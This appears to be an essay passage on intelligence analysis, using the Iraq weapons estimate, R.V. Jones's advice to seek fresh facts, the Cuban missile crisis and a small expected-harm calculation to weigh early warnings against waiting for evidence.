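### The estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. An official American commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

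Analysts had some reason to expect weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s. In 1991 the agencies had learned how much of Iraq's nuclear programme they had missed, including the calutrons, and they were determined not to underestimate Iraq again.

The commission found that this expectation had shaped how analysts read the evidence. They took a certain type of tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons, although such trucks also had ordinary uses. They believed that activity at suspect sites had increased, partly because satellites were photographing those sites more often. The interpreters who identified the missiles in Cuba had also relied on characteristic vehicles, but they could compare the photographs with exact measurements of a particular missile, which was far stronger evidence than a truck that might carry water.

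Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories and later admitted that he had made them up. German intelligence questioned him and passed on his claims in about a hundred reports. A reader who did not know that these reports came from one man could mistake them for a large body of evidence.

The dispute over aluminium tubes is harder to reconcile with Jones's advice. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength tubes, and CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy objected that the tubes were badly suited to this and matched the ones Iraq used for artillery rockets. They were right, but most other agencies overruled them. However, the Army's conventional-weapons specialists had wrongly said the tubes were unlikely to be for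 rockets, because the specifications seemed stricter than a rocket needed. They made the mistake Jones described, judging Iraq's rockets by what a sensible engineer would do.

So neither keeping experts in charge nor overruling them is a safe rule. The Energy Department's specialists had a physical reason why the tubes would make poor centrifuges and could point to an Iraqi rocket of the same size, while the Army's specialists had only an opinion about how carefully someone else would build a rocket. Analysts would have seen that difference if they had followed Jones's advice and questioned both groups as they would any other source.

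### When to raise the alarm

Jones thought an intelligence officer who suspects a new danger should "seek fresh facts" before raising an alarm, and wanted the phrase in every officer's creed. The V-2 alarm of 1943 was his main example of a warning that came too early to be useful. Leaders who are warned repeatedly also learn to ignore the next warning.

Waiting for facts can be fatal if the danger develops quickly. *Photo Interpretation and the Cuban Crisis* (1963) includes pictures of a missile site near San Cristóbal where construction was just starting on 14 October and was nearly complete three days later. According to NGA, five sites in Cuba were operational by 27 October. If officials had delayed the U-2 flight by another two weeks, Kennedy would have learned of the missiles only when crews were ready to fire them.

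A rough calculation shows how the two risks compare. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a threat is real. A false alarm would do 1 unit of harm, and an attack without warning would do 50. If she raises the alarm now, the expected harm is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If she waits for better evidence, and q is the probability that a real threat matures before she gets it, the expected harm is 0.1 × q × 50 = 5q. Waiting is better as long as q is below 0.18. If each false alarm also makes leaders less willing to listen, raising its harm to 3 units, waiting is better as long as q is below 0.54.

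The calculation assumes that an alarm would prevent the attack, that the new evidence would settle the question, and that collecting it has no drawbacks. Collecting it can be dangerous. Late in 1942, Jones's section wanted to confirm some details of the radar in German night fighters, so a British aircraft flew as bait to record its signals. A night fighter attacked it 11 times and wounded nearly all the crew. As they flew home in the damaged aircraft, they dropped their worst-wounded member by parachute over Canterbury with the log of observations, in case the rest did not survive the landing.
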